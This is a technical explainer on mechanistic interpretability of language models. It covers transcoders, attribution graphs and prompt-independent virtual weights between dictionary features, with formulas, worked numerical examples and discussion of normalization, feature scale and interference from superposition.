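# Prompt-specific attributions and prompt-independent virtual weights between dictionary features

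## Background: features, transcoders and two ways to connect them

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to describe this computation in terms a person can follow. Such a description might explain why the model gave a particular answer on a particular prompt, or it might be more like a wiring diagram that shows which parts of the model drive which other parts, regardless of the prompt.

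Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give a good example of an answer about one prompt in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They gave Qwen-3 14B, an open language model, a text ending in "Someone who handles financial records is", and the model continued with "an" rather than "a". They traced this choice to internal units that stand for the word "accountant" and were active before the model produced it.

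The wiring question is harder. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with a hypothetical case. Suppose an experiment on one input shows that a unit for Polish surnames helps to switch on some later unit. No measurement on a single input can show whether English surnames would switch it on too, or whether there are inputs where the Polish-surname unit is active and the later unit stays off.

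Interpretability researchers now have two ways to measure the connection between two units, and both use the same underlying tools. They can measure how much one unit contributed to the other on a given prompt, or they can multiply fixed vectors from the two units to get a number that is the same on every prompt.

### The residual stream, attention and the MLP

A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, keeps one vector for each token of its input. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers, and each layer adds its output to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. A layer reads from the stream by applying a linear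 map to it, and writes to it by adding a vector. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds the negative. Some neurons, whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, may do this.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, using several heads that work independently. A head's query and key weights (the QK circuit) determine its attention pattern, which is how strongly each token draws on each earlier token. Its output and value weights (the OV circuit) determine what information it copies from those tokens. Once the pattern is fixed, the copying is linear. Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining two runs of the model, the first to record all the attention patterns and the second with those patterns held fixed. In an attention-only model, ignoring normalization, the second run is a linear function of the input tokens.

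The other part is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each token separately. It maps the stream to a wide row of neurons, passes each neuron's value through a nonlinear activation function, and maps the result back into the stream.

Because reading and writing are both linear, one can multiply the output weights of one layer by the input weights of any later layer to get a direct connection between them, however many layers lie in between. Elhage and colleagues named these products virtual weights. An MLP's activation function prevents this linear analysis from extending through it, so the models they analyzed in 2021 had at most two layers and no MLPs, although MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They thought the clearest way forward would require individually interpretable neurons, but they had found few of those.

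### Superposition, and why researchers replace neurons

Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is that models have more to represent than they have dimensions. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written into the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

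*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed how a network can represent more features than its activation space has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in that space. A space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but for many more that are almost perpendicular, and a network in superposition uses these. The drawback is interference, which means that when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. Interference is low if the features are sparse, meaning rarely active, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together and a nonlinear function can cut off the small amounts of noise that remain.

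The demonstration used very small networks trained on synthetic data. One was trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were dense, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were sparse, it began to represent more of them. In a version with twenty features and five dimensions, a purely linear network kept only the five most important features at every level of sparsity, so representing more features than dimensions depends on the nonlinearity. The paper says it is very unclear how far these results carry over to real language models.

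If superposition is roughly right, we should look for directions rather than neurons, and we can learn these directions from data. The usual tool is a sparse dictionary, an auxiliary network trained to reconstruct the model's activity on each token using only a few vectors from a very large learned set. The literature now calls each unit of such a dictionary a feature. A feature is active on few inputs and ideally represents one concept. The best-known type of sparse dictionary is the sparse autoencoder, which takes in the activations at one point in the model and reconstructs them.

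### From sparse autoencoders to transcoders

A sparse autoencoder yields readable features, but not fixed connections between them across an MLP. A feature just before the MLP and one just after it each tend to be a dense mixture of very many neurons, and every neuron has its own nonlinearity. The gradient between the two features therefore changes from input to input, because it depends on where each of those neurons sits on its activation curve, which depends on everything else in the prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that averaging over many inputs doesn't really help, since the average no longer gives the connection's importance on any one input.

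A transcoder avoids the problem through a different training target. It takes the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output, so that it can stand in for the MLP itself. Every feature i has two vectors. The encoder vector is the direction the feature reads from the residual stream: the transcoder takes its dot product with the MLP's input x and adds a bias, which gives the feature's pre-activation. A threshold function, in the 2024 work a ReLU, then turns every negative value into zero, and what comes through is the feature's activation. The decoder vector is the direction the feature writes: the transcoder multiplies it by the activation and sums over all features. In matrix form,

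$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where z lists the activations, the rows of W_enc are the encoder vectors and the columns of W_dec are the decoder vectors. Training minimizes the squared difference between TC(x) and the true MLP output, plus a penalty on the sum of the activations, which keeps most of them at zero.

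Replacing the MLP with the transcoder removes the neurons and their activation functions from the path between features. An active feature adds a scaled vector to the residual stream, and a later feature's pre-activation is a linear function of that stream. The direct effect of one feature on another's pre-activation is therefore linear, and Dunefsky and colleagues could split it into a factor that depends on the prompt and a factor that doesn't. The claim is limited to the pre-activation because the later feature's own threshold is still nonlinear. Some of what a feature responds to is visible from the weights alone. For one feature in the first MLP of GPT2-small, they ranked the whole vocabulary by how strongly each token's embedding raises the feature's pre-activation. The top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all pieces of European surnames and most of them Polish.

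The change of target doesn't seem to make features much harder to interpret. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 for a sparse autoencoder. With samples this small, the difference doesn't favor either method.

Whether learned features are needed at all is again in dispute. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that many features are close copies of single MLP neurons, with encoder and decoder directions that nearly match the neuron's own. These "neuron features" make up a minority of each dictionary but around half of all feature activations in late layers. The paper also tested keeping only the most active neurons in each MLP. With a small trained linear correction, this pruned model matched the original's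 output distribution better than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the MLP's output less well. Transcoders did clearly better on fine-grained concepts. For a set of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature fired on the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best-matching neuron almost never did.

The most awkward result for the wiring question is that most features lacked a strong match when the dictionary was retrained. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a dictionary of about 32,000 features twice from different random starts. About 9,800 features had a strong match in the other run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. A weight between two features without a strong match is constant across prompts, but a second training run may not produce that pair.

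### Cross-layer transcoders

An ordinary transcoder reconstructs the output of one MLP. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) instead uses a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features still reads from the residual stream at one layer, but has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later layer. The reconstruction of each MLP output is the sum of what all features at that layer and earlier layers write to it. The threshold function is a JumpReLU, which gives zero below a cutoff and leaves the value unchanged above it.

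Cross-layer transcoders have extra decoders because models often carry the same concept through many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them all into features at layer 1. This makes explanations much shorter, but it may also hide some of the model's computation. With per-layer transcoders, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model does this too, the cross-layer transcoder misses it.

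The largest dictionary for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active per token.

### The local replacement model

Replacing every MLP with its transcoder reconstruction gives what Ameisen and colleagues call the replacement model. With the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Still, a model that disagrees with the original this often is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer.

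So researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes the procedure. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and normalization statistics (the divisors that rescale the stream before it enters a layer). The replacement model uses these frozen values instead of computing its own. At each layer, they also add back the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's version of it. On that prompt, the replacement's activations and outputs then match the original's exactly, and the only remaining nonlinearities are the features' own thresholds.

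The match is exact by construction, so it isn't evidence that the features are the right ones. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. A better test is to perturb both models in the same way and compare their responses. One layer after the perturbation, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, which is decent, but the discrepancies grew considerably in later layers.

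Each of the fixes also leaves something unexplained. The error terms have no inputs and no interpretation, and on one deliberately scrambled request for malware they accounted for almost everything on the scrambled tokens. Freezing attention leaves out why heads attend to the words they do. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally" when a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off at "Aunt". The local replacement model shows information flowing from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but not the interesting part, which is why any head attended to that word.

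### Attribution graphs and fixed weights

Ameisen and colleagues build an attribution graph from the local replacement model. The graph's nodes are the active features, token embeddings, error terms and candidate outputs, and its edges are the direct linear effects between them. The graph is specific to its prompt because the activations, attention patterns and errors differ between prompts.

The encoder and decoder vectors are the same on every prompt, so the dictionary also supplies virtual weights. When the term was introduced in 2021, these weights connected whole layers, but here they connect individual features. Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders for both attributions and virtual weights in 2024, and *Circuit Tracing* does the same, though it covers the attribution graphs at much greater length. *Circuit Tracing* describes the ideal for circuit research as a set of interpretable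 units whose connections are valid on every input, and it says its own graphs fall short because they are valid only locally. Virtual weights don't depend on the input, but they proved harder to interpret than the graphs, partly because many of the largest ones connect features that are never active together.

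## How an edge on one prompt is computed and which part of it is a fixed weight

Take two features that are active on the same prompt, a source s and a target t in a later layer. The target can be on the same token as the source or on a later token, because a language model's attention looks only backward. The edge from s to t in an attribution graph is one number, the amount that s adds to t's pre-activation on that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues write it as a product:

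$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, and $w_{s\to t}$ is how much the target's pre-activation rises for each unit of source activation. It is a derivative in the local replacement model, with the activations of all other features held at their values on the prompt. Because direct effects in that model are linear, multiplying the derivative by the whole activation gives the source's exact contribution. In an ordinary neural network, the same calculation would only approximate it.

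The derivative has a formula of its own:

$$w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} e_t^{\top} J_{\ell}\, d_s^{\,\ell}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The vector $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the decoder vector that the source adds to the MLP output of layer ℓ. The frozen Jacobian $J_\ell$ converts a change in the residual stream at the source's token, just after layer ℓ, into the resulting change at the target's token, just before the target reads. The dot product with the target's encoder vector $e_t$ then gives the change in the target's pre-activation. The sum covers the layers that a cross-layer feature writes to, stopping before the target's own layer because that layer's MLP output arrives too late for the target to read. In an ordinary transcoder, each feature has only one decoder vector, so the sum has one term. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong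 and colleagues, 2026) uses this single-term form for Gemma-3-4B, a model that takes images and text.

Edges from token embeddings and error terms are simpler because these nodes have no separate activation. Each edge is the product of the whole embedding or error vector, the Jacobian and the encoder vector. For an edge into an output token, that token's unembedding vector replaces the encoder vector $e_t$. Unembedding vectors convert the final residual stream into logits, the scores from which the model computes its probabilities. Hanna and Ameisen first subtract the mean of all unembedding vectors, which makes sense because raising every logit by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities.

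### Why the edges add up

Everything in the residual stream is there because some part of the model wrote it. The edges into a feature therefore add up to its pre-activation $h_t$, apart from constants:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \sum_{s} A_{s\to t}$$

The sum runs over every active feature, embedding and error term that can reach the target. The constant $\beta_t$ collects the target's encoder bias and the contributions of any bias vectors elsewhere in the model. If a feature has incoming edges of 5, −2 and 1 and a constant of −1, its pre-activation is 3. (Ameisen and colleagues print this sum with w where A belongs, which looks like a slip, since the activations would then drop out. Yang and colleagues print it with A.)

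This fully accounts for the target's pre-activation, but not for the threshold function applied to it. For a ReLU feature that hardly matters, because an active feature's activation equals its pre-activation. Some transcoders instead use a Top-k rule, which keeps only the k largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) conditions on the target being among the k features kept, after which the same linear accounting applies. This is reasonable, though the edges then don't explain why the target was kept instead of the features ranked just below the top k.

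Hanna and Ameisen describe how to compute edges without writing out the Jacobian, using backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing derivatives in a neural network. They freeze the attention patterns, normalization and feature activations, inject the target's encoder vector at the point where the target reads the stream, and backpropagate from there. This produces a gradient vector at every earlier point in the network. A node's edge to the target is the dot product of the vector the node wrote and the gradient at the point where it was written.

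One backward pass gives all the edges into one target, so the compute required grows linearly with the number of active features. Ameisen and colleagues report that even short prompts can produce graphs with millions of edges. Their default pruning removes about nine in ten nodes and cuts the number of edges by a factor of roughly 500.

### Residual-direct, attention-direct and indirect routes

The Jacobian combines every path a signal can take from the source to the target without passing through another feature. To find the part that stays the same across prompts, we have to separate these paths.

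At each layer between source and target, the signal either stays in the residual stream unchanged or goes through one of the attention heads. A head multiplies the signal by the head's OV matrix and by the attention weight between the two tokens on this prompt. Multiplying the steps along one route gives a matrix for that route, and summing the matrices of all routes gives the Jacobian. If the target is three layers above the source on the same token, and each layer has eight heads, there are nine options at each layer and 729 routes, only one of which uses no heads.

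Ameisen and colleagues call that single route residual-direct and the 728 others attention-direct. An edge is the sum of the contributions from all these routes. They call influence indirect when the source changes another feature, which then changes the target. The edge excludes indirect influence because w holds all other features fixed. Indirect influence appears in the graph as a chain of two or more edges.

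One of the paper's examples contains both direct and indirect influence. Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer research model completes the acronym with "DAG". Features for the word "Digital" influence this output indirectly by driving features that promote saying the word's first letter in the right place, which in turn promote "DAG". The "Digital" features also have an edge straight to "DAG", which must be attention-direct because "Digital" is several tokens before the prediction.

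In the "accountant" case, Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the features for the planned word raise the probability of "an" directly or through other features. When they switched these planning features off and let the rest of the model respond, performance on "an" examples fell, and when they turned them up, it rose a lot. They then repeated both interventions with all the other features frozen, which blocks indirect influence. Switching the planning features off now did less harm, and turning them up hurt performance as often as it helped. So the direct edges from these features were a poor guide to their importance, and features that promote "a" or "an" seem to mediate much of the effect.

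To rank features by their total influence, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of all edges and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to one. Calling the resulting matrix $\hat{A}$, they add up the strengths of chains of every length:

$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I-\hat{A})^{-1} - I$$

They compared these scores with the measured effect on the downstream feature of removing the upstream feature from the underlying model. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good evidence that chains of edges track real effects, but the graph is still misleading for plenty of individual pairs.

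### The part that stays fixed

If we ignore normalization, nothing acts on the signal between the source and the target on the residual-direct route. The Jacobian is therefore the identity matrix, and w is the dot product of the decoder and encoder vectors.

Dunefsky and colleagues derived this product in 2024, starting from the target. Suppose the target is active, so that its ReLU makes no difference, and set its bias aside. Its activation is then $e_t \cdot x$, where x is the residual stream just before the target's MLP. Because x is the sum of the outputs of all earlier layers, an earlier MLP contributes $e_t$ times that MLP's output. Once the transcoder stands in for that MLP, the share that belongs to feature s is

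$$\underbrace{a_s}_{\text{changes with the prompt}}\;\underbrace{(d_s \cdot e_t)}_{\text{the same on every prompt}}$$

The second factor is the virtual weight. The replacement step is an approximation that is only as accurate as the transcoder. An attribution graph compensates with prompt-specific error terms, but virtual weights have no equivalent correction.

For a cross-layer transcoder, Ameisen and colleagues add up all the decoder vectors that the source writes before the target reads, and take the inner product of the sum with the encoder vector:

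$$V_{s\to t} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\,\ell},\; e_t \Big\rangle$$

The decoder vectors can be summed first only because the residual stream carries them all forward in the same way. On attention-direct routes, each vector needs its own Jacobian, because a vector written at layer 3 can pass through the heads of layer 4 but one written at layer 6 cannot.

V is defined for every pair of features in which the source comes before the target, even if no prompt has ever activated both. A dictionary of 10 million features spread over 17 layers has tens of trillions of values of V.

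Chains of features also have a fixed part. Suppose s drives a middle feature m, which drives t, all on the same token and through the residual stream. In the algorithm of Dunefsky and colleagues, the contribution of s to t along this chain is $a_s V_{s\to m} V_{m\to t}$ if m is active and zero otherwise. The weights are the same on every prompt, but the chain contributes only on prompts where every middle feature is active. This is one reason a full table of virtual weights doesn't describe how the model behaves.

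The virtual weight between two features contributes to an edge only when both features are on the same token, because only attention carries information between tokens. If the source is on an earlier token than the target, the whole edge comes from attention, however large the virtual weight is.

Even an edge within one token rarely consists of V alone. Heads can attend to the token they are on, and the softmax that produces attention weights never gives a weight of exactly zero. Each head between the source and the target therefore adds at least a little to the edge, unless its OV matrix sends nothing from the source to the target.

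### Tokens, outputs and attention heads

The same multiplication works for anything that writes to the residual stream and anything that reads from it.

The fixed weight from a token to a feature is the dot product of the token's embedding with the feature's encoder vector. Dunefsky and colleagues call the list of these weights over the whole vocabulary the feature's de-embedding, and they used it to rank tokens for the surname feature. The dot product of a feature's decoder vector with a token's unembedding vector measures how strongly the feature promotes that token directly. For a cross-layer feature, the decoder vectors from its own layer to the last must be summed first. Hanna and Ameisen list the highest and lowest of these dot products when they label a feature. Subtracting the mean unembedding vector shifts every entry in a feature's list by the same amount, so it changes which entries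 are positive but not their order.

Attention heads have fixed weights too. For a head h with OV matrix $W^h_{OV}$ between the source and the target, the weight is

$$V^{h}_{s\to t} = e_t^{\top}\, W^{h}_{OV}\, d_s$$

Each head has one such number for every pair of features. Dunefsky and colleagues suggest multiplying the target's encoder vector by the transpose of the OV matrix. The result acts like the encoder vector of a feature placed before the head, and its de-embedding shows which tokens would activate the target if the head attended to them.

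Like V, $V^h$ is the same on every prompt. To get the edge on a given prompt, $V^h$ is multiplied by the source's activation and by the attention weight, which can be anywhere between nearly zero and one. When two heads act in sequence, the product includes both attention weights. Ameisen and colleagues mention virtual weights that pass through attention heads in a note, but they focus on the residual-direct ones because attention makes the others harder to analyze.

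Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, did write out the weights that involve attention. Their model has a single layer, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and four heads. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features on its MLP and then computed every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and output tokens. The weights fall into six families:

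- tokens to features
- tokens to logits
- features to logits
- tokens to features through a head
- tokens to logits through a head
- pairs of tokens to attention scores

"Tokens" here includes positions, which have their own embeddings in this model. No feature's output passes through an attention head, because attention comes before the MLP in the model's only layer.

Multiplying out the matrices turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. Judging by the matrix sizes, more than four fifths of these involve attention, so their effect on a given input depends on where the heads attend. The last family consists of fixed weights that help determine the attention pattern. Unlike the others, they aren't part of an attribution edge, because the edge is computed with that pattern held constant.

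### Normalization

Turner and colleagues chose a model without normalization, so each of their virtual weights is exactly a product of the model's matrices and the transcoder's. Most language models normalize by dividing the residual stream at each token by a measure of its overall size. They usually also multiply each dimension by a learned constant, which is easy to absorb into the encoder vectors. The divisor can't be absorbed because it depends on everything in the stream at that point.

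Writing $\sigma_t$ for the frozen divisor in front of the target's MLP, the residual-direct contribution is

$$\frac{a_s\, V_{s\to t}}{\sigma_t}$$

So the same source activation can contribute different amounts on two prompts, even when attention isn't involved. For a single target on a single token, the normalization divisor is the same for every source, so normalization doesn't change the order of their residual-direct contributions. It may change the order when contributions are compared across tokens or across targets in different layers.

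An attention head also reads a normalized stream, so a signal that passes through one head is divided twice, once where the head reads it at the source's token and once where the target reads the result. Normalization can therefore change the balance between the residual-direct and attention-direct parts of an edge, as well as rescale the whole edge.

Dunefsky and colleagues leave normalization out of their main formula. In their implementation they treat it as multiplication by a constant, which they estimate by comparing the length of the activation vector before and after normalization. They cite earlier work suggesting that this is reasonable.

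The table collects the fixed numbers and the factors that each of them needs on a particular prompt.

| Connection | Fixed number | What changes with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Feature to later feature, same token | summed decoder vectors · encoder vector | source activation, divisor before the target |
| Token embedding to feature, same token | embedding · encoder vector | divisor before the target |
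| Feature to output token, predicted at the same position | summed decoder vectors · unembedding vector (minus the mean) | source activation, final divisor |
| Feature to later feature through one head | encoder vector · OV matrix · decoder vector | source activation, attention weight, divisors before the head and before the target |

### A worked example

Imagine a residual stream with only three dimensions and no normalization. The source has the decoder vector (2, 0, 1) and the target has the encoder vector (1, 3, −1). Their virtual weight is

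$$V = 2\cdot 1 + 0\cdot 3 + 1\cdot(-1) = 1$$

One attention head lies between the two features. Its OV matrix negates the first dimension of the residual stream and sets the others to zero, so it turns the source's decoder vector into (−2, 0, 0). The dot product of this result with the target's encoder vector gives a head-mediated weight of −2. Like the virtual weight, this number is the same for every prompt.

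Now put both features on the same token, with a source activation of 4, and let α be the attention that the head pays to that token. The edge is

$$A = 4\,(1 - 2\alpha)$$

If α is 0.5 on some prompt, the residual stream adds 4 to the target's pre-activation and the head subtracts 4. The edge is therefore 0, and an attribution graph for that prompt would not connect the two features. If α is 0.1, the edge is 3.2. If the token is the first in the text, the head can attend only to that token, so α must be 1 and the edge is −4. The source's activation and both fixed weights are the same in all three cases, so a researcher who knew only that V equals 1 would expect an edge of 4 each time.

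If the source is on an earlier token than the target, the first term disappears and the edge is −8α. The edge is then negative on every prompt, although the virtual weight is positive.

Normalization also changes the edge. Suppose the divisor is 2 both where the head reads and where the target reads. With α at 0.5, the head's contribution relative to the residual stream's is half what it was, so the two routes no longer cancel and the edge is 4(1 − 0.5)/2 = 1.

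Now suppose the source is a cross-layer feature with two decoder vectors, (2, 0, 1) for the first layer and (0, 1, 0) for the second. A target in the second layer reads only the first vector, so the virtual weight is still 1. A target in the third layer with the same encoder vector reads the sum of both, (2, 1, 1), so the virtual weight is 4.

Turner and colleagues found a cancellation very much like the one in this example in their trained model. One transcoder feature is active almost only on line breaks, mainly in blocks of code. Its largest positive virtual weights, however, come from positions in the text, so someone reading only these residual-direct weights would wrongly conclude that the feature depends on where a token is. The same positions also reach the feature through the attention heads. Plotting one input against the other across 271 stretches of text gave a slope of −0.993,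 and the fit explained about 91% of the variance. The two inputs add up to a nearly constant amount, which at its largest is only about 30% of what the feature needs to become active.

### Two meanings of "virtual weight"

Researchers use the term "virtual weight" for both the inner product V and the derivative w on a particular prompt, and this makes the literature harder to follow. In a single paper, Ameisen and colleagues describe w as the virtual weight of the local replacement model, viewed as one big neural network, and later use the same term for V. Yang and colleagues use it only for w.

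*DifFRACT* (2026), a paper on circuit tracing in diffusion models, splits the edge into an activation and a "virtual weight" and labels only the activation as input-dependent. The virtual weight in its formula also depends on the input, because it contains a gradient from the stored forward pass. The paper acknowledges this in the next sentence, so only the labels are misleading, not the mathematics. It also describes edges from error terms as having no input-dependent factor, on the grounds that each error is a stored constant, but the errors are constant only within one run of the model and change with the input.

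The fixed weight can also be mistaken for the whole gradient. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* states that the gradient between two features reduces to the fixed dot product of decoder and encoder, because the residual stream is linear. This holds when the residual stream is the only route between the features and normalization plays no part. When there is attention in between, the dot product gives only the part of the gradient that passes directly through the residual stream. *Circuit Insights* (2025) also starts from the fixed product, but notes that later work made attributions more reliable by adding a Jacobian term.

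Published formulas can differ in smaller ways. Following Ameisen and colleagues, *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) defines an attribution score from decoder vectors, a frozen Jacobian and an encoder vector. The formula has no separate factor for the source's activation, so, taken literally, the score is w and not A.

In the worked example, V is 1 on every prompt, while w is 0 when the attention weight is 0.5 and 0.8 when the attention weight is 0.1. If w from one prompt is reported as a virtual weight, a reader could easily assume that it holds on every prompt. It is clearer to reserve "virtual weight" for V and to call w a local derivative.

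### Why raw weights have no common scale

The virtual weight V is fixed once the transcoder is trained. But every feature has an arbitrary scale, so a virtual weight of 10 isn't necessarily a stronger connection than a virtual weight of 1.

Choose any feature of a ReLU transcoder and any positive number c. Multiply the feature's encoder vector and bias by c, and divide its decoder vector by c. The pre-activation is now c times as large, and so is the activation, because ReLU(cx) = c·ReLU(x) for positive c. When the larger activation multiplies the smaller decoder vector, c cancels:

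$$(c\,a_s)\,\frac{d_s}{c} = a_s\, d_s$$

The feature writes exactly what it wrote before, on every input, and the transcoder still computes the same function. But every virtual weight into the feature is now c times as large, and every virtual weight out of it is c times as small. (For a JumpReLU feature, one also has to multiply the cutoff by c.)

If c is 10 for the source in the worked example, its decoder vector becomes (0.2, 0, 0.1), and its virtual weight to the target falls from 1 to 0.1. Its activation rises from 4 to 40, so the residual-direct contribution is still 4. Someone ranking the target's inputs by raw weight would now put this feature much further down the list, although the model and the transcoder's output have not changed.

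This problem also affects attribution edges, but less. Rescaling the source doesn't change its outgoing edges, as the example shows. Rescaling the target by c multiplies all the edges into it by c, because an edge is measured in units of the target's pre-activation. It is therefore safe to compare edges into the same feature, but not edges into different features. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this in their influence scores by first scaling the edges into each node to sum to one. The scale of edges into output tokens isn't arbitrary, because the scale of the logits affects the model's probabilities.

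Most of the training losses in use don't determine the scale. Ameisen and colleagues penalize a function of each feature's activation multiplied by the length of its decoder vectors, and Turner and colleagues weight activations by decoder length in a similar way. The product is the same for every c, so the loss doesn't depend on the scale, and the scale that results depends on how training started and how it went. The loss that Dunefsky and colleagues print does depend on the scale, because it penalizes the activations alone, but this doesn't help, since smaller activations with longer decoder vectors lower the penalty without making the reconstruction any worse.

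Top-k transcoders are a partial exception. They keep only the k largest activations on a token, so making one feature's activation ten times as large can push another feature out of the top k and change the transcoder's function. This restricts the choice of scale, but it doesn't give the decoder vectors equal lengths, so it doesn't make the raw weights directly comparable.

The usual way to remove this freedom is to fix a norm. We can divide each feature's decoder vector by its length and multiply its encoder vector by the same amount. An activation of 1 then means that the feature writes a vector of length 1 to the residual stream. In the example, the source's decoder vector (2, 0, 1) has a length of about 2.24, so after rescaling, the source has a virtual weight of about 0.45 to the unchanged target and an activation of about 8.9. Their product is still 4. The target would need the same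 rescaling, using the length of its own decoder vector. For a cross-layer feature, we can use the length of all its decoder vectors joined into one long vector. Ameisen and colleagues use the same length in their penalty. Giving all encoder vectors the same length would be just as legitimate and could produce a different ranking, so anyone comparing virtual weights should state the convention used.

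Fixing a norm makes virtual weights comparable as vectors, but features still differ in how strongly and how often they activate, and some pairs with large weights are never active together. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that they began studying attribution graphs mainly to avoid the weights that arise because features share a narrow residual stream.

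## Why many large virtual weights never act

A model with more features than dimensions has to let the features' directions overlap, and each overlap adds something to the virtual weights. Even a perfect dictionary wouldn't solve this, as Turner and colleagues point out, because its features would still write to and read from a residual stream with too few dimensions, so the connections between them would overlap too. Researchers call this weight superposition. Interference weights are the virtual weights that result from it and either do nothing for the model or make it worse.

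A small calculation shows where interference comes from. Suppose a target feature t ought to respond to certain source features k, each with an ideal strength $w^*_k$, and suppose all decoder vectors have length 1. A simple way to build the target's encoder vector is to add up the decoder vectors of its sources in those proportions:

$$e_t = \sum_k w^*_k\, d_k$$

The virtual weight from any feature s, needed or not, is then

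$$V_{s\to t} = d_s\cdot e_t = w^*_s + \sum_{k\neq s} w^*_k\,(d_s\cdot d_k)$$

The first term is the connection the target needs, and it is zero for an unrelated feature. The second term is interference. It is guaranteed to be zero only if the decoder vectors are all perpendicular to each other, which is impossible because there are more features than dimensions. A trained model can find a better encoder vector than this plain sum, but it can't remove the interference for every feature at once.

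Chris Olah described the general case in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). Imagine two layers, both in superposition, with an ideal weight from each feature i in the first to each feature j in the second. If the features have directions $u_i$ and $v_j$, the real weight matrix stores each ideal weight along the combination of its two directions, and all of them share the same matrix. The interference between the connection i→j and the connection k→l depends on the product

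$$(u_i\cdot u_k)\,(v_j\cdot v_l)$$

If both overlaps are 0.02, their product is 0.0004. If the two connections have the same source, the source overlap is 1 and the product is 0.02. Connections that share an endpoint therefore interfere much more than connections that share neither. Olah added that weights, unlike features, seem able to interfere in helpful ways.

This account assumes that each stored weight is the sum of the ideal weights, but Olah and colleagues have since come to doubt this. In their counterexample, a layer must double two features that share a single dimension, where the model represents one as +1 and the other as −1. The additive rule gives a shared weight of 2·1·1 + 2·(−1)·(−1) = 4, but a weight of 2 doubles both features correctly. They suggest that in some cases the stored weight is closer to the maximum of the ideal weights than to their sum.

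### The size of the overlaps if directions were random

For a rough idea of scale, take unit vectors that point in random directions in d dimensions. The inner product of two such vectors behaves like one coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of the d coordinates sum to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the inner product has a standard deviation of 1/√d. When d is large, its distribution is close to normal, and the largest of N draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above zero. So

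$$\text{typical overlap}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt d},\qquad \text{largest of } N\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{d}}$$

With 10 million vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the typical overlap is 0.016, and any one vector's largest overlap with the others is about 0.089.

An overlap of 0.089 is small compared with a vector's overlap of 1 with itself, but a target's real weights may also be small. Suppose a target has 400 real sources, each with an ideal weight of 0.05. Its encoder vector, built as above, has a length of about 1, so the virtual weight from an unrelated feature is typically 0.016. If we keep only virtual weights above 0.05, we lose about 200 of the 400 real connections, because interference lowers their weights below the threshold. We also keep about 7,000 connections from unrelated features. A target with a single source of weight 1 would not have this problem.

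Could training arrange the vectors much better than chance? Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, give a classical lower bound on the total overlap. For N unit vectors in d dimensions,

$$\sum_{i\neq j}(d_i\cdot d_j)^2\;\ge\;\frac{N(N-d)}{d}$$

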